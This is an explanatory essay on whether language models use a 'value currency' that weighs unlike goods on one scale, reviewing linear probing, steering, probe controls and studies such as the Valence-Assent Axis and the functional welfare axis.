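# Common-scale tradeoffs as a test for a value currency in language models

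## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models now choose between options that differ in kind, and researchers can record what happens inside a model while it chooses. In a hypothetical case, two models each manage the budget of a small charity. Each has enough money this month for either 300 meals for families who are short of food or 20 hours of tutoring for children who have fallen behind at school, and both models buy the meals.

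The first model has a single internal state that marks both the meals and the tutoring as good, but it chooses between them using a separate rule, something like "food comes before schooling". That rule gives the same answer for 30 meals as for 3,000. The second model computes an amount of a single internal quantity for each option, say 6 units for the meals and 5 for the tutoring, and chooses the option with more. If the money bought only 200 meals, their amount might drop to 4, and the second model would choose the tutoring.

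The first model has a *shared value concept*, a representation of good and bad that several tasks draw on, whether or not it determines the model's choices. The second has a *value currency*, an internal quantity that puts unlike goods on one scale and determines which of them the model chooses. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, splits a currency into two components, a shared format and the use of that format to compare options. A shared format is a single graded measure that covers items of different kinds. The rule-following model could have this format, even a finely graded one, and still lack a currency, because it never compares the grades.

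Goods of the same kind don't raise this problem. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (2013) contrasts choosing between one piece of chocolate and two, which only requires counting, with choosing between chocolate and a salad, which requires weighing taste against health.

*Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) describes one system that works without a common currency and another that has one. The giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it encounters, including other slugs' eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them because a hormone released during laying stops its mouth from moving. This behaviour is orderly and good for the slug's offspring, but it involves no comparison between the value of the eggs and the value of a meal. A conventional chess program uses a currency because it assigns a number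 to each position it generates and chooses its move using those numbers.

An observer could still describe the slug as if it were maximising something. Spurrett therefore separates an "ultimate" currency, a ranking that fits the pattern in an agent's choices, from a "proximal" one, a set of value states that the process of selection actually uses. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, makes much the same distinction between formal and mechanistic currencies. A value currency, as defined above, is the proximal and mechanistic kind, and the model must use it when it decides. Sripada points out that a common measure can be used earlier, during learning. Rewards of many kinds, added up in one unit, strengthen some actions and weaken others, and the trained agent then acts on those strengths without using the unit again.

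Some researchers already use the word "currency" for language models. In 2026 experiments that Williams reviews, Han and colleagues trained a small model on a text maze with rewarding and penalising tiles. They found an axis in the model's activity that also tracked success on unrelated questions, and called this axis analogous to the common currency that neuroscientists look for in brains. Williams replies that they report no separate magnitude for each option and no comparison between magnitudes.

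### Utility as an order and as an amount

Economists and philosophers describe an agent by its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as indifferent between A and B when it considers each at least as preferable as the other. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option has the higher number.

How much those numbers mean depends on the kind of utility. Suppose a chooser ranks the meals above the tutoring and the tutoring above a sports day. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 300, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. *Ordinal* utility represents only the order. *Cardinal* utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps. If the meals are at 6, the tutoring at 5 and the sports day at 2, then the step from sports day to tutoring is three times the step from tutoring to meals. The unit and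 the zero point are still conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing them doesn't change the ratio between two gaps.

The difference between a ranking and cardinal values matters when the chooser faces a new combination, such as the tutoring and the sports day together against the meals. If doing nothing counts as 0 and the values of separate goods add up, the pair is worth 7 and the meals 6. The chooser can't get an answer from the ranking alone unless it also includes that bundle.

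Sripada's definition of a currency requires an internal dimension that represents the sizes of values, or of the differences between them, on a single shared scale. A state that encodes only which option is better does not qualify. An agent could instead choose by rank, as in the decision-by-sampling model, an influential account of human choice. Sripada also lists rules that tie an action to a situation, and habits that favour an action in proportion to how often the agent has produced it before. A model with a shared value concept could choose in any of these ways.

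### Looking inside a language model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand. Each layer of the model then revises the list. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called *activations*. They change with every text, whereas the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

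The *residual stream* is the running version of that list at each token's position. It begins as the token's embedding, each layer adds to it, and the model decodes the final version into a prediction of the next token (*Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions*, 2025). Information that one layer computes about the meals can therefore reach later layers.

A list of several thousand activations marks a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a *direction* is a line through that space. To measure a point's position along the line, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds the products to get one number. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats it as broadly established that many high-level properties of a model's behaviour, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal,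 lie along approximately straight lines of this sort. A *value direction* is a line along which some measure of goodness or preference varies. The term leaves open whether the variation comes from a concept or a currency.

A *linear probe* finds such a line from examples. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand task descriptions, stores the activations x for each, and pairs them with the quantity to predict, for instance a score for how strongly the model favours that task over others. The probe is the formula that best fits the pairs:

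predicted score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting the formula does not change the language model. A quantity has *decodability* if the probe predicts it well on tasks not used to fit the probe. *Transfer* means that a probe or direction from one task also works on another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe of this form to models' choices between tasks and called its w the preference vector.

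Gilg and colleagues were looking for an evaluative representation, meaning one of how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. Both the concept and the currency are evaluative, but a probe may pick up something descriptive instead. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, warns that if a model prefers mathematics, a probe for preference may just learn to detect mathematics.

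*Line of Sight* (2025) notes that probes often find features with no causal relevance to the model. To test whether a direction affects the model's behavior, researchers use *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. The activation x becomes x + c·v, where v is the direction and c sets the strength and sign. The direction v can be the w of a probe, which is one of several recipes in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. In the charity case, a researcher could add a value direction at the tokens that describe the tutoring and check whether the model buys tutoring more often.

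The choice itself appears at the output. After the last layer the model produces a raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula named softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When the prompt asks for "A" (meals) or "B" (tutoring), the two logits u fix the odds between the answers:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / τ

The left side is the *log-odds* of A over B, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring other answers, equal logits give A and B a 50 percent chance each. A logit gap of 1 in A's favor gives A about 73 percent, a gap of 2 about 88 percent and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Equal steps in log-odds change the percentage less as the choice becomes more one-sided, so log-odds are the better scale for comparing the strength of two influences.

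Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility plus some random noise. They interpret the gap between a model's output logits as a scaled difference in cardinal utility, assuming the scale stays constant from prompt to prompt. The rule-following charity model also ends with logits for "A" and "B", so a gap between them does not show that a model used a value currency earlier in its computation. The gap can also contain *response bias*, a tendency towards one answer, position or "yes" that does not depend on what the options are worth. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu can change the value a model attaches to it.

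### Many drives or one optimizer

One motive for the question comes from *shard theory*, an account of how agents acquire values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, and *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises the post. Pope and Turner describe values as influences on decisions, built up by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, grow stronger. This forms a "shard", a drive that steers behaviour in similar situations. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, applies the theory to neural networks that learn by reinforcement. An agent with values of this kind has many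 drives, each with its own triggers, and these drives need not share a common measure.

Udell expects the larger shards to bargain, since they all have to act through the same outputs. If they bargain badly, the agent flips back and forth, like a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. If they bargain perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it were maximising one blended utility function. A currency shared by all the drives would be one sign that they had merged into a single optimizer. In the charity model, the feeding drive and the schooling drive would then use the same units, and 300 meals would trade for the same number of tutoring hours whether the conversation had begun with hunger or with school. If the drives had stayed separate, the exchange rate could differ with the *context*, meaning the prompt, persona, question format or set of options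 within which the model chooses.

### The argument for tradeoffs as the test

Three premises lead to the conclusion that a researcher who wants to tell a currency from a concept should study tradeoffs.

1. A shared value concept is enough for decodability. If a model represents a free meal as good and a cruel prank as bad, a probe can recover the difference, whatever mechanism later settles the choice.
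2. A shared value concept is enough for transfer. If two tasks draw on the same representation of good and bad, a probe or direction from one can work on the other, even if neither task involves weighing unlike goods.
3. Only a value currency predicts orderly tradeoffs and orderly shifts in them. Tradeoffs are orderly when the choice turns at definite quantities, so many meals against so many hours, and when the exchange rates between different pairs of goods fit together. Shifts are orderly when a change to the internal quantity moves those turning points in the direction, and by the amount, that a common scale implies.
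4. Therefore only tradeoffs, and shifts in tradeoffs, can separate the two hypotheses. Decodability and transfer cannot.

The third premise has a long history outside the study of language models. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes a single common scale as a central axiom of economic models of choice, and as mathematically necessary for internally consistent choices. Spurrett recounts experiments in which rats chose between things to taste and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats' choices took account of what they gave up, and they valued the two rewards together at roughly the sum of their separate values. From these results, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover inferred in 1996 that orderly choice of this kind requires the brain to represent all competing rewards on "a single, common dimension". The word "only" in the third premise extends that inference to every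 mechanism without a currency, including rules far more elaborate than "food comes before schooling".

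## What decoding a value signal shows

The argument's first premise is that a model can contain a decodable value signal without using it to make choices. A network with only two internal numbers shows how this is possible.

Suppose the network chooses between two options, A and B. It computes h₁, which is 1 when only A is food, −1 when only B is food and 0 otherwise. It also computes h₂, the value of A minus the value of B, counting each meal as 0.02 units and each hour of tutoring as 0.25. The output step multiplies both numbers by fixed weights and adds them:

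log-odds of A over B = 4·h₁ + 0·h₂

| Option A | Option B | h₁ | h₂ | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 meals | 20 hours | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| 200 meals | 20 hours | 1 | −1 | 98% |
| 30 meals | 20 hours | 1 | −4.4 | 98% |

A linear probe fitted to the true difference in value on a few hundred offers puts a weight of 0 on h₁ and 1 on h₂, and it also predicts the difference exactly on new offers. The fitting doesn't use the output weights, so the probe would be just as accurate if the output weight on h₂ were 10 instead of 0. With an output weight of 0, steering h₂ by any amount changes the probe's reading but not the choice.

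The probe's reading can predict the choices. If most offers include plenty of meals, the food is usually also the more valuable option, so a positive h₂ goes along with a choice of A. Only offers like 30 meals against 20 hours, where the food rule and the values favor different options, show that h₂ doesn't affect the choice.

Trained language models also carry information that their answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any training as assistants, a linear probe separated true from false statements perfectly. Laubrock scored the models' own answers with d′, a measure of separation that is 0 at chance, at most 4.54 for this set, and negative when false statements score higher than true ones. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88.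 Fine-tuning on example answers raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54, while the probes still separated the statements perfectly.

A wrong answer alone would be weaker evidence, because information can reach the output without changing the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a model that always gives the same answer, although the logit of another answer tracks the correct one exactly. Only the final step of picking the highest logit hides the information. Laubrock's result avoids this problem because it uses the log-odds of "True" over "False", not just the top answer.

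### Controls on probes since 2019

Early critics worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading out information the model had already encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task but 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26 points.

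For a value probe, the equivalent control would give each kind of good a random score. A probe that learned those scores as easily as the real ones could be memorising which good is which. The value probe in the two-number network would rightly pass this control because h₂ is present, but selectivity doesn't test whether the network uses h₂.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can decode information that a network's task does not require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one encoder, the probe's accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 80.4 percent when the encoder was trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing.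 Part of this accuracy came from word embeddings already trained on large amounts of text. When the encoders started from random embeddings, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 percent, again about the same whether or not tense was useful. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, encoders also retained some information about whether a string contained a "c", which the researchers had inserted at random. Ordinary training can therefore produce something like h₂ in a network even when its task does not require it.

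The next step was to remove the information and measure the effect on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. The researchers fitted a probe, deleted the direction it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information in this way cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 89.7. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2 percent. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the deletion hurt word prediction. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that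 word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

Many researchers since then have used a shortcut, deleting only the single direction that the first probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a network writes the same quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy equally well. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, but y is still present in both cases. In small models that tracked brackets and other simple sequences, Jiang found that new probes recovered the original accuracy after the single deletion in every case checked. Repeated deletion reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on such tasks by 71 and 89 percent, while random deletions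 of the same size reduced it by under 3 percent. The models relied for most of their accuracy on representations that had looked inert under the shortcut.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of narrower features, and ranked the features once by how much the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Deleting shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent.

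Likewise, the value direction that classifies best is not always the best for steering. A 2023 post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, looked in Llama-2-7b-chat for directions that distinguish the more pleasant of two scenarios from the less pleasant. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, classified best, at about 83 percent. Random directions reached about 60 percent, which makes that a better baseline than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the later layers, the logistic regression direction was significantly worse than most other methods at steering the model towards cheerful text, and after it was removed, a new classifier was about as accurate as before.

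### Human preference in a looped transformer

A decoding result can depend heavily on its controls. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which its author corrected twice, used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin ran the model on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the final reply, and tried to predict from the activations which reply a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2 percent accuracy for a small neural network called the evaluator and 84.5 percent for a linear probe. The third version, from November 2026, reports 64.7 and 61.5 percent.

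Most of the evaluator's lead came from response bias. It took in both replies and gave a positive score when it favoured the first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin swapped the replies, accuracy fell from 94.9 percent (in a rerun of the original test) to 19.2, because in about three quarters of the pairs the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first. The corrected test scores each pair in both orders. If s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first, a pair counts as correct when

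½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)] > 0

A fixed bonus for first place raises both scores equally, and the subtraction cancels it.

The linear probe's score of 84.5 percent had a different cause. For each pair of replies, its data included the difference Δ between their activations, and also −Δ with the opposite label. Kirin had split these rows at random, so Δ was often in the training set and −Δ in the test set. Since w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), a probe that had learned to classify Δ correctly would also classify −Δ correctly. Keeping all rows from the same pair on one side of the split prevents this.

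The second version fixed this but introduced an error in the other direction. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which cut off the replies in long conversations. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 were identical, either because of this cutoff or from the start. The test counted them all as mistakes, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5 percent. Keeping the end of each conversation instead raised the accuracy again.

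A weak but real signal remains. Always picking the longer reply gets 51.8 percent, so length alone can't explain the probe's 61.5 percent. But the preferences in this study were people's, and Ouro made no choices itself, so the probe can show at most that the model's activations carry some information about what people like.

Kirin's first version also concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies, not as a score for each. This matters for a value currency, which needs an amount for each option before any comparison. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) could be stored as comparisons but not as scores. The evidence for stored comparisons was that the linear probe on differences far outperformed a probe on single replies, which scored 21.75 percent, well below chance. That low score also came from a leak, because most test replies had a partner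 in the training data with nearly the same text and the opposite label.

Even without the leak, the argument could not have worked. The probe on differences computes

w · (h_c − h_r) = w · h_c − w · h_r

where h_c and h_r are the activations for the chosen and rejected replies. The right-hand side is one score for each reply, followed by a subtraction. The researcher's probe does the subtracting, so its success is no sign that the model compared anything. With the errors fixed, the probe trained on single replies ranked the same pairs correctly 60.8 percent of the time, within a point of the probe on differences.

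A non-linear probe can respond to how two replies relate. Kirin trained one network that read both replies together, which reached 65.6 percent, and another that scored each reply separately, which reached 64.9 percent. The 0.7-point gap has a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question is unresolved under the rule Kirin had fixed in advance.

### Comparing a probe with the text

A probe may recover only what is obvious from the words of the prompt. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained to predict the same labels from the text instead of the activations. Its inputs are often counts of words and word pairs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms such a classifier.

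If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success can be explained without anything the network computed. In another of Laubrock's experiments, on whether a person or an AI had written a short German chat message, the baseline, a word-frequency classifier, reached a d′ of 1.73, while the probes had a median of 1.35.

A probe that beats a text baseline doesn't show that the activations contain more information about the label than the prompt does. The prompt determines the activations, and processing can't add information, a point that *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes formally. The network can, however, make information easier to extract. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes barely beat the text baseline before a model had written out its reasoning and beat it clearly afterwards, which suggests that the reasoning made the coming decision easier to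 decode. A better text classifier might still close such a gap. The strongest classifiers are language models themselves and may contain evaluative structure of their own, as Gilg and colleagues concede about their baseline for the preference vector.

A probe that does worse than the baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the information either. A good text classifier could work out the value of 300 meals from the words "300 meals", even if the model has a currency and uses its own internal amount. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tried to decode where a path that a model had *not* chosen would have led. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2 percent of the time, against 19.5 percent for a baseline that had the text and the model's choice. Sion treats this as a limit on that probe, not as proof that the model represents no alternatives.

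Better test items help more than a better baseline. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether text embeddings place people with the same opinion close together. On ordinary statements, one embedding model picked the right match 65.2 percent of the time. When it had to choose between the same opinion in different words and an opposite opinion in the same vocabulary, its accuracy fell to 48.3 percent, about chance. A similar test for a value probe could use "300 meals, all fresh" and "300 meals, all spoiled". A probe that passes is detecting more than vocabulary, but what it detects could still have no effect on the model's output.

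### When a failed probe counts as evidence

Decodability is necessary for a linear currency, even though it isn't sufficient. If a model gives every option an amount m = w · h + b and chooses the option with the larger amount, a linear probe with the same w and b reads those amounts exactly. So if a researcher has enough examples, looks in the right place and still finds nothing, that is evidence against a linear currency there. Ravichander and colleagues argue more generally that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one.

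The reply holds even if the amount is spread over thousands of activations, because a linear probe adds them all up. It is weaker if the parts are at different token positions or layers. The model might represent the number of meals at one token and the value of a meal at another, and combine them only where it answers, so a probe at either token would miss the total.

Linear probes can miss a non-linear code entirely. Suppose a network stores the value of the first option as a positive number and the value of the second as a negative one, so that 6 and 5 become +6 and −5. Adding them gives +1, so the network correctly chooses the first. If a researcher pools options from both positions, a high value is as likely to appear far below zero as far above it, and the best linear probe does no better than guessing the average. Separate probes for each position would succeed, but a researcher would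 think to fit them only if they suspected this code.

Some codes don't follow a single line. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, and *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites work that found numbers arranged on a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear code had been shown to play a causal role. More recently, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though three kinds of decoder, one of them non-linear, had failed to find the answer. A model can therefore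 use information that the available probes miss, though this was uncommon in that experiment.

More flexible probes would catch more of these codes, but they also find structure too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a researcher can match any algorithm to any neural network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. A researcher who tries a non-linear probe after a linear one fails should therefore also run it on an untrained copy of the model.

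## What transfer across tasks shows

The argument's second premise is that a shared value concept is enough for transfer. Two studies are a good test of this premise because each found a direction that transfers to tasks quite unlike the one it came from, and each has prompted comparisons with a common currency. Neither study involved a model giving up some of one good for more of another.

### An axis that joins "good" with "true"

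In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) began with 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model, to answer A if it supported the statement and B if it opposed it. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9. For each statement, they stored the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

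The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most (the first principal component), then the line along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. The method doesn't use the model's answers, but they ran it on 134 statements that the model supported about as often as it opposed, so the difference between supporting and opposing was likely to make up much of the variation.

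At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3 percent of the variance. A statement's position along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892, while no other component's correlation reached 0.3. Lu and colleagues chose this layer because the component from the A/B version and the one from the ratings matched best there, with a correlation of 0.761.

Next they steered along this axis at every token while the model judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. Steering towards the "support" end made the model judge headlines as more positive, whether it answered with a letter or gave a rating. This happened in all eight models they tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

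Lu and colleagues compared the original axis with axes from two further tasks. In one, the model classified 80 words, such as "Gain" and "Loss", as positive or negative. In the other, it judged 100 statements about the order of letters, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". The researchers took the first principal component of each task as its axis, then projected the same activations onto it and onto the original axis. The two sets of projections had a correlation of 0.964 for the word task and 0.995 for the letter task. The researchers named the original axis the *Valence-Assent Axis* because it covers both what is good (valence) and agreement with factual claims (assent).

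Those two figures overstate how similar the axes are. The paper's supplement compares the axes directly, entry by entry, and finds a correlation of 0.556 with the word axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. A simple case shows how both sets of figures can be right. Suppose the activations for statement i are s_i·t, where t is the truth axis, with length 1, and s_i is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The reading along another axis v is

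v · (s_i t) = s_i (v · t)

If activations in the letter task varied only along t, the reading along v would be the reading along t multiplied by the same constant for every statement. The two readings would then correlate perfectly even if v and t overlapped only a little. Real activations also vary in other directions, but a correlation of 0.995 mainly means that the letter task varies mostly along one line and that the Valence-Assent Axis is not at right angles to it. The overlap of 0.64 is still real, since two random lists of several thousand numbers would overlap far less.

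### Assent as a rival explanation

Lu and colleagues contrast a modular design, in which a model has a separate system for each kind of judgement, with a domain-general design, in which one system serves them all. Their example of a domain-general design is the common currency theory from neuroscience. Their results are evidence against separate systems. But a shared concept of good and bad or a general signal of agreement would also be domain-general, so a model without modules may still have no common currency.

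Assent explains the letter result better than a currency does. If the Valence-Assent Axis were a currency, a true statement about the alphabet and a policy the model supports could have the same reading, and they would then be worth the same to the model. It is hard to see what that would mean, because the model can't get more or less of the fact that "a" comes before "b". If the axis measures assent, equal readings mean only that the model is equally ready to endorse both.

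The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues measured how well readings in the letter task predicted a model's own answers and how well they predicted the truth, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which answered only 51 percent of the questions correctly, the readings scored 1.000 for its own answers and 0.706 for the truth. The readings predicted the model's own answers better than the truth in seven of the eight models. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, where they scored 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth.

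Steering also changed the main model's reasoning before it answered. When steered towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and then agreed. In another task, the model evaluated claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth", and stronger steering shifted both its argument and its conclusion from opposing the claim to supporting it. A greater readiness to agree with the statement in the prompt would produce this behaviour, but placing a higher value on some good would do so only if the model also treats "right" as a good thing to answer.

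Assent in this narrow sense does not cover every case, because a model that classifies "Gain" as positive isn't agreeing with a claim. The axis may instead mark the favourable end of whatever contrast the prompt sets up, such as support over oppose, right over wrong, or positive over negative. That would make it a broad evaluative concept, with assent as one of its uses.

Response bias may also contribute to the transfer. The prompts for the A/B task, the headline task with letters and the letter-order task all list the favourable answer first, so a tendency to choose the first answer would carry over between them. That tendency can't explain the ratings, where 0 comes first and is the unfavourable end. Asking the charity model whether it *opposes* buying 300 fresh meals would separate assent from goodness more cleanly, because a push towards assent would favour "yes" and a push towards goodness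 would favour "no".

### The apple and the banana

Lu and colleagues also had the model choose between two words after a meaningless string of X's, with word order balanced. Eighty pairs had opposite valence, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and 20 were neutral, such as "apple" and "banana". Steering along the axis shifted choices in the valenced pairs, with a slope of 0.795. The slope for neutral pairs was 0.03 (95 percent interval −0.017 to 0.080), so there was no clear effect.

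It is tempting to read this as a sign that the axis carries value, since it had an effect only where value was at stake. It is equally tempting to read it as evidence against a currency, since apples and bananas are goods and a currency ought to price them. The experiment supports neither reading, because the push was the same at every token. Suppose the model does have a currency, assigns the apple an amount V_apple and the banana an amount V_banana, and chooses the fruit with more. A push that adds c to both amounts leaves the difference where it was:

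(V_apple + c) − (V_banana + c) = V_apple − V_banana

A model would therefore show no effect whether or not it had a currency. To test for a currency, a researcher would have to add the push only at the tokens for one of the fruits.

The effect on valenced words needs no currency either. A model computes each word's logit by multiplying its final activations by a list of weights for that word, e. If later layers pass the push along unchanged, adding c·v to the activations changes the logit gap between "correct" and "incorrect" by

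c · v · (e_correct − e_incorrect)

The push changes the gap because the two lists of weights differ along a good–bad direction. It barely changes the gap between "apple" and "banana", whose weights hardly differ along that direction. The push has made the model more likely to output a positive word, without changing what either option is worth.

Other concepts behave in the same way. In a check reported in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered a model with vectors for concepts other than valence and asked it for a one-word choice. In most cases the choice shifted towards the word for the targeted concept. Finding a clean axis is not unusual either. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) applied its recipe for a valence axis to 20 further concepts and got a working axis for every one, with 17 scoring above 0.95 on the same scale from 0.5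 to 1.

### The functional welfare axis

A value signal learned from ordinary text is mixed with everything people say about good and bad things. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train several language models in a maze of emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral, such as a ruler and a receipt. At each step the model moved in one of four directions. In *functional-wellbeing* (Africa), an outside replication, the rewarded tile adds 20 points, the punished tile subtracts 10, and each ordinary step subtracts 0.1.

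After training, Han and colleagues extracted one vector for rewarded trajectories and one for punished trajectories, each from differences in average activations. They then used these vectors to steer the models on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, express less confidence, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively, abandoning a line of reasoning and starting again. It also raised the probability of words for failure and impossibility. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

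The results held when Han and colleagues swapped which emoji earned the reward, and across model families, sizes and training algorithms. The results largely held when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. The vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that the maze training drew on an axis the models already had. They call it a *functional welfare axis*, meaning an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the models experience anything.

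Part of their case is that the reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Some of the opposition comes from the way the vectors are calculated. There are three groups of activations, for reward, punishment and ordinary path tiles, and the method subtracts from each group the average of the other two. If the groups were equally far apart, this alone would give a cosine of −0.5. Africa's figure of −0.54 for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the replication also reports −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, down from +0.15 early in training. A Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at +0.09. The vectors were also opposed when only the path average was subtracted, which would give +0.5 for equally spaced groups.

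This transfer is harder to dismiss than the transfer between "support" and "positive", because a ruler emoji has no obvious connection to refusing a request. But what transferred may not be something a model could use to weigh options.

### A price or an estimate of how things are going

In reinforcement learning theory, the *state value* V(s) is the reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a in that situation. An agent that chooses between A and B by their action values compares Q(s, A) with Q(s, B). V(s) doesn't help with this choice because it is the same for both actions.

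A price is like an action value because it applies to an option, while an estimate of how well things are going applies to the situation. Suppose the charity model is halfway through the month and its accounts don't balance. A low estimate might lead it to recheck its sums or hand the task back to a person, but it wouldn't determine how many meals to give up for an hour of tutoring.

A state estimate could still serve as a currency if the model computed one for each outcome it considered, as a chess program does for each position. The charity model would have to compute one estimate for the month in which it buys the meals and another for the month in which it buys the tutoring, then choose by comparing them. Williams objects that Han and colleagues report no separate magnitude for each option, which matters because this comparison would require one for each.

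Most of the effects that Han and colleagues found are consistent with an axis that estimates how well the model is doing. A system that is failing has reason to doubt its answer, go back over its steps and describe its progress gloomily. Refusal is the closest of these effects to a choice between options, but the model isn't weighing the request against an amount of something else. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, a post about how to improve such states, notes that the axis both registers whether the model is succeeding and drives its reactions to failure, so pushing a failing model up the axis may leave it less able to notice that it is failing. That concern makes sense if the axis monitors progress, but it wouldn't apply to a change in how options are valued, such as raising the price of tutoring.

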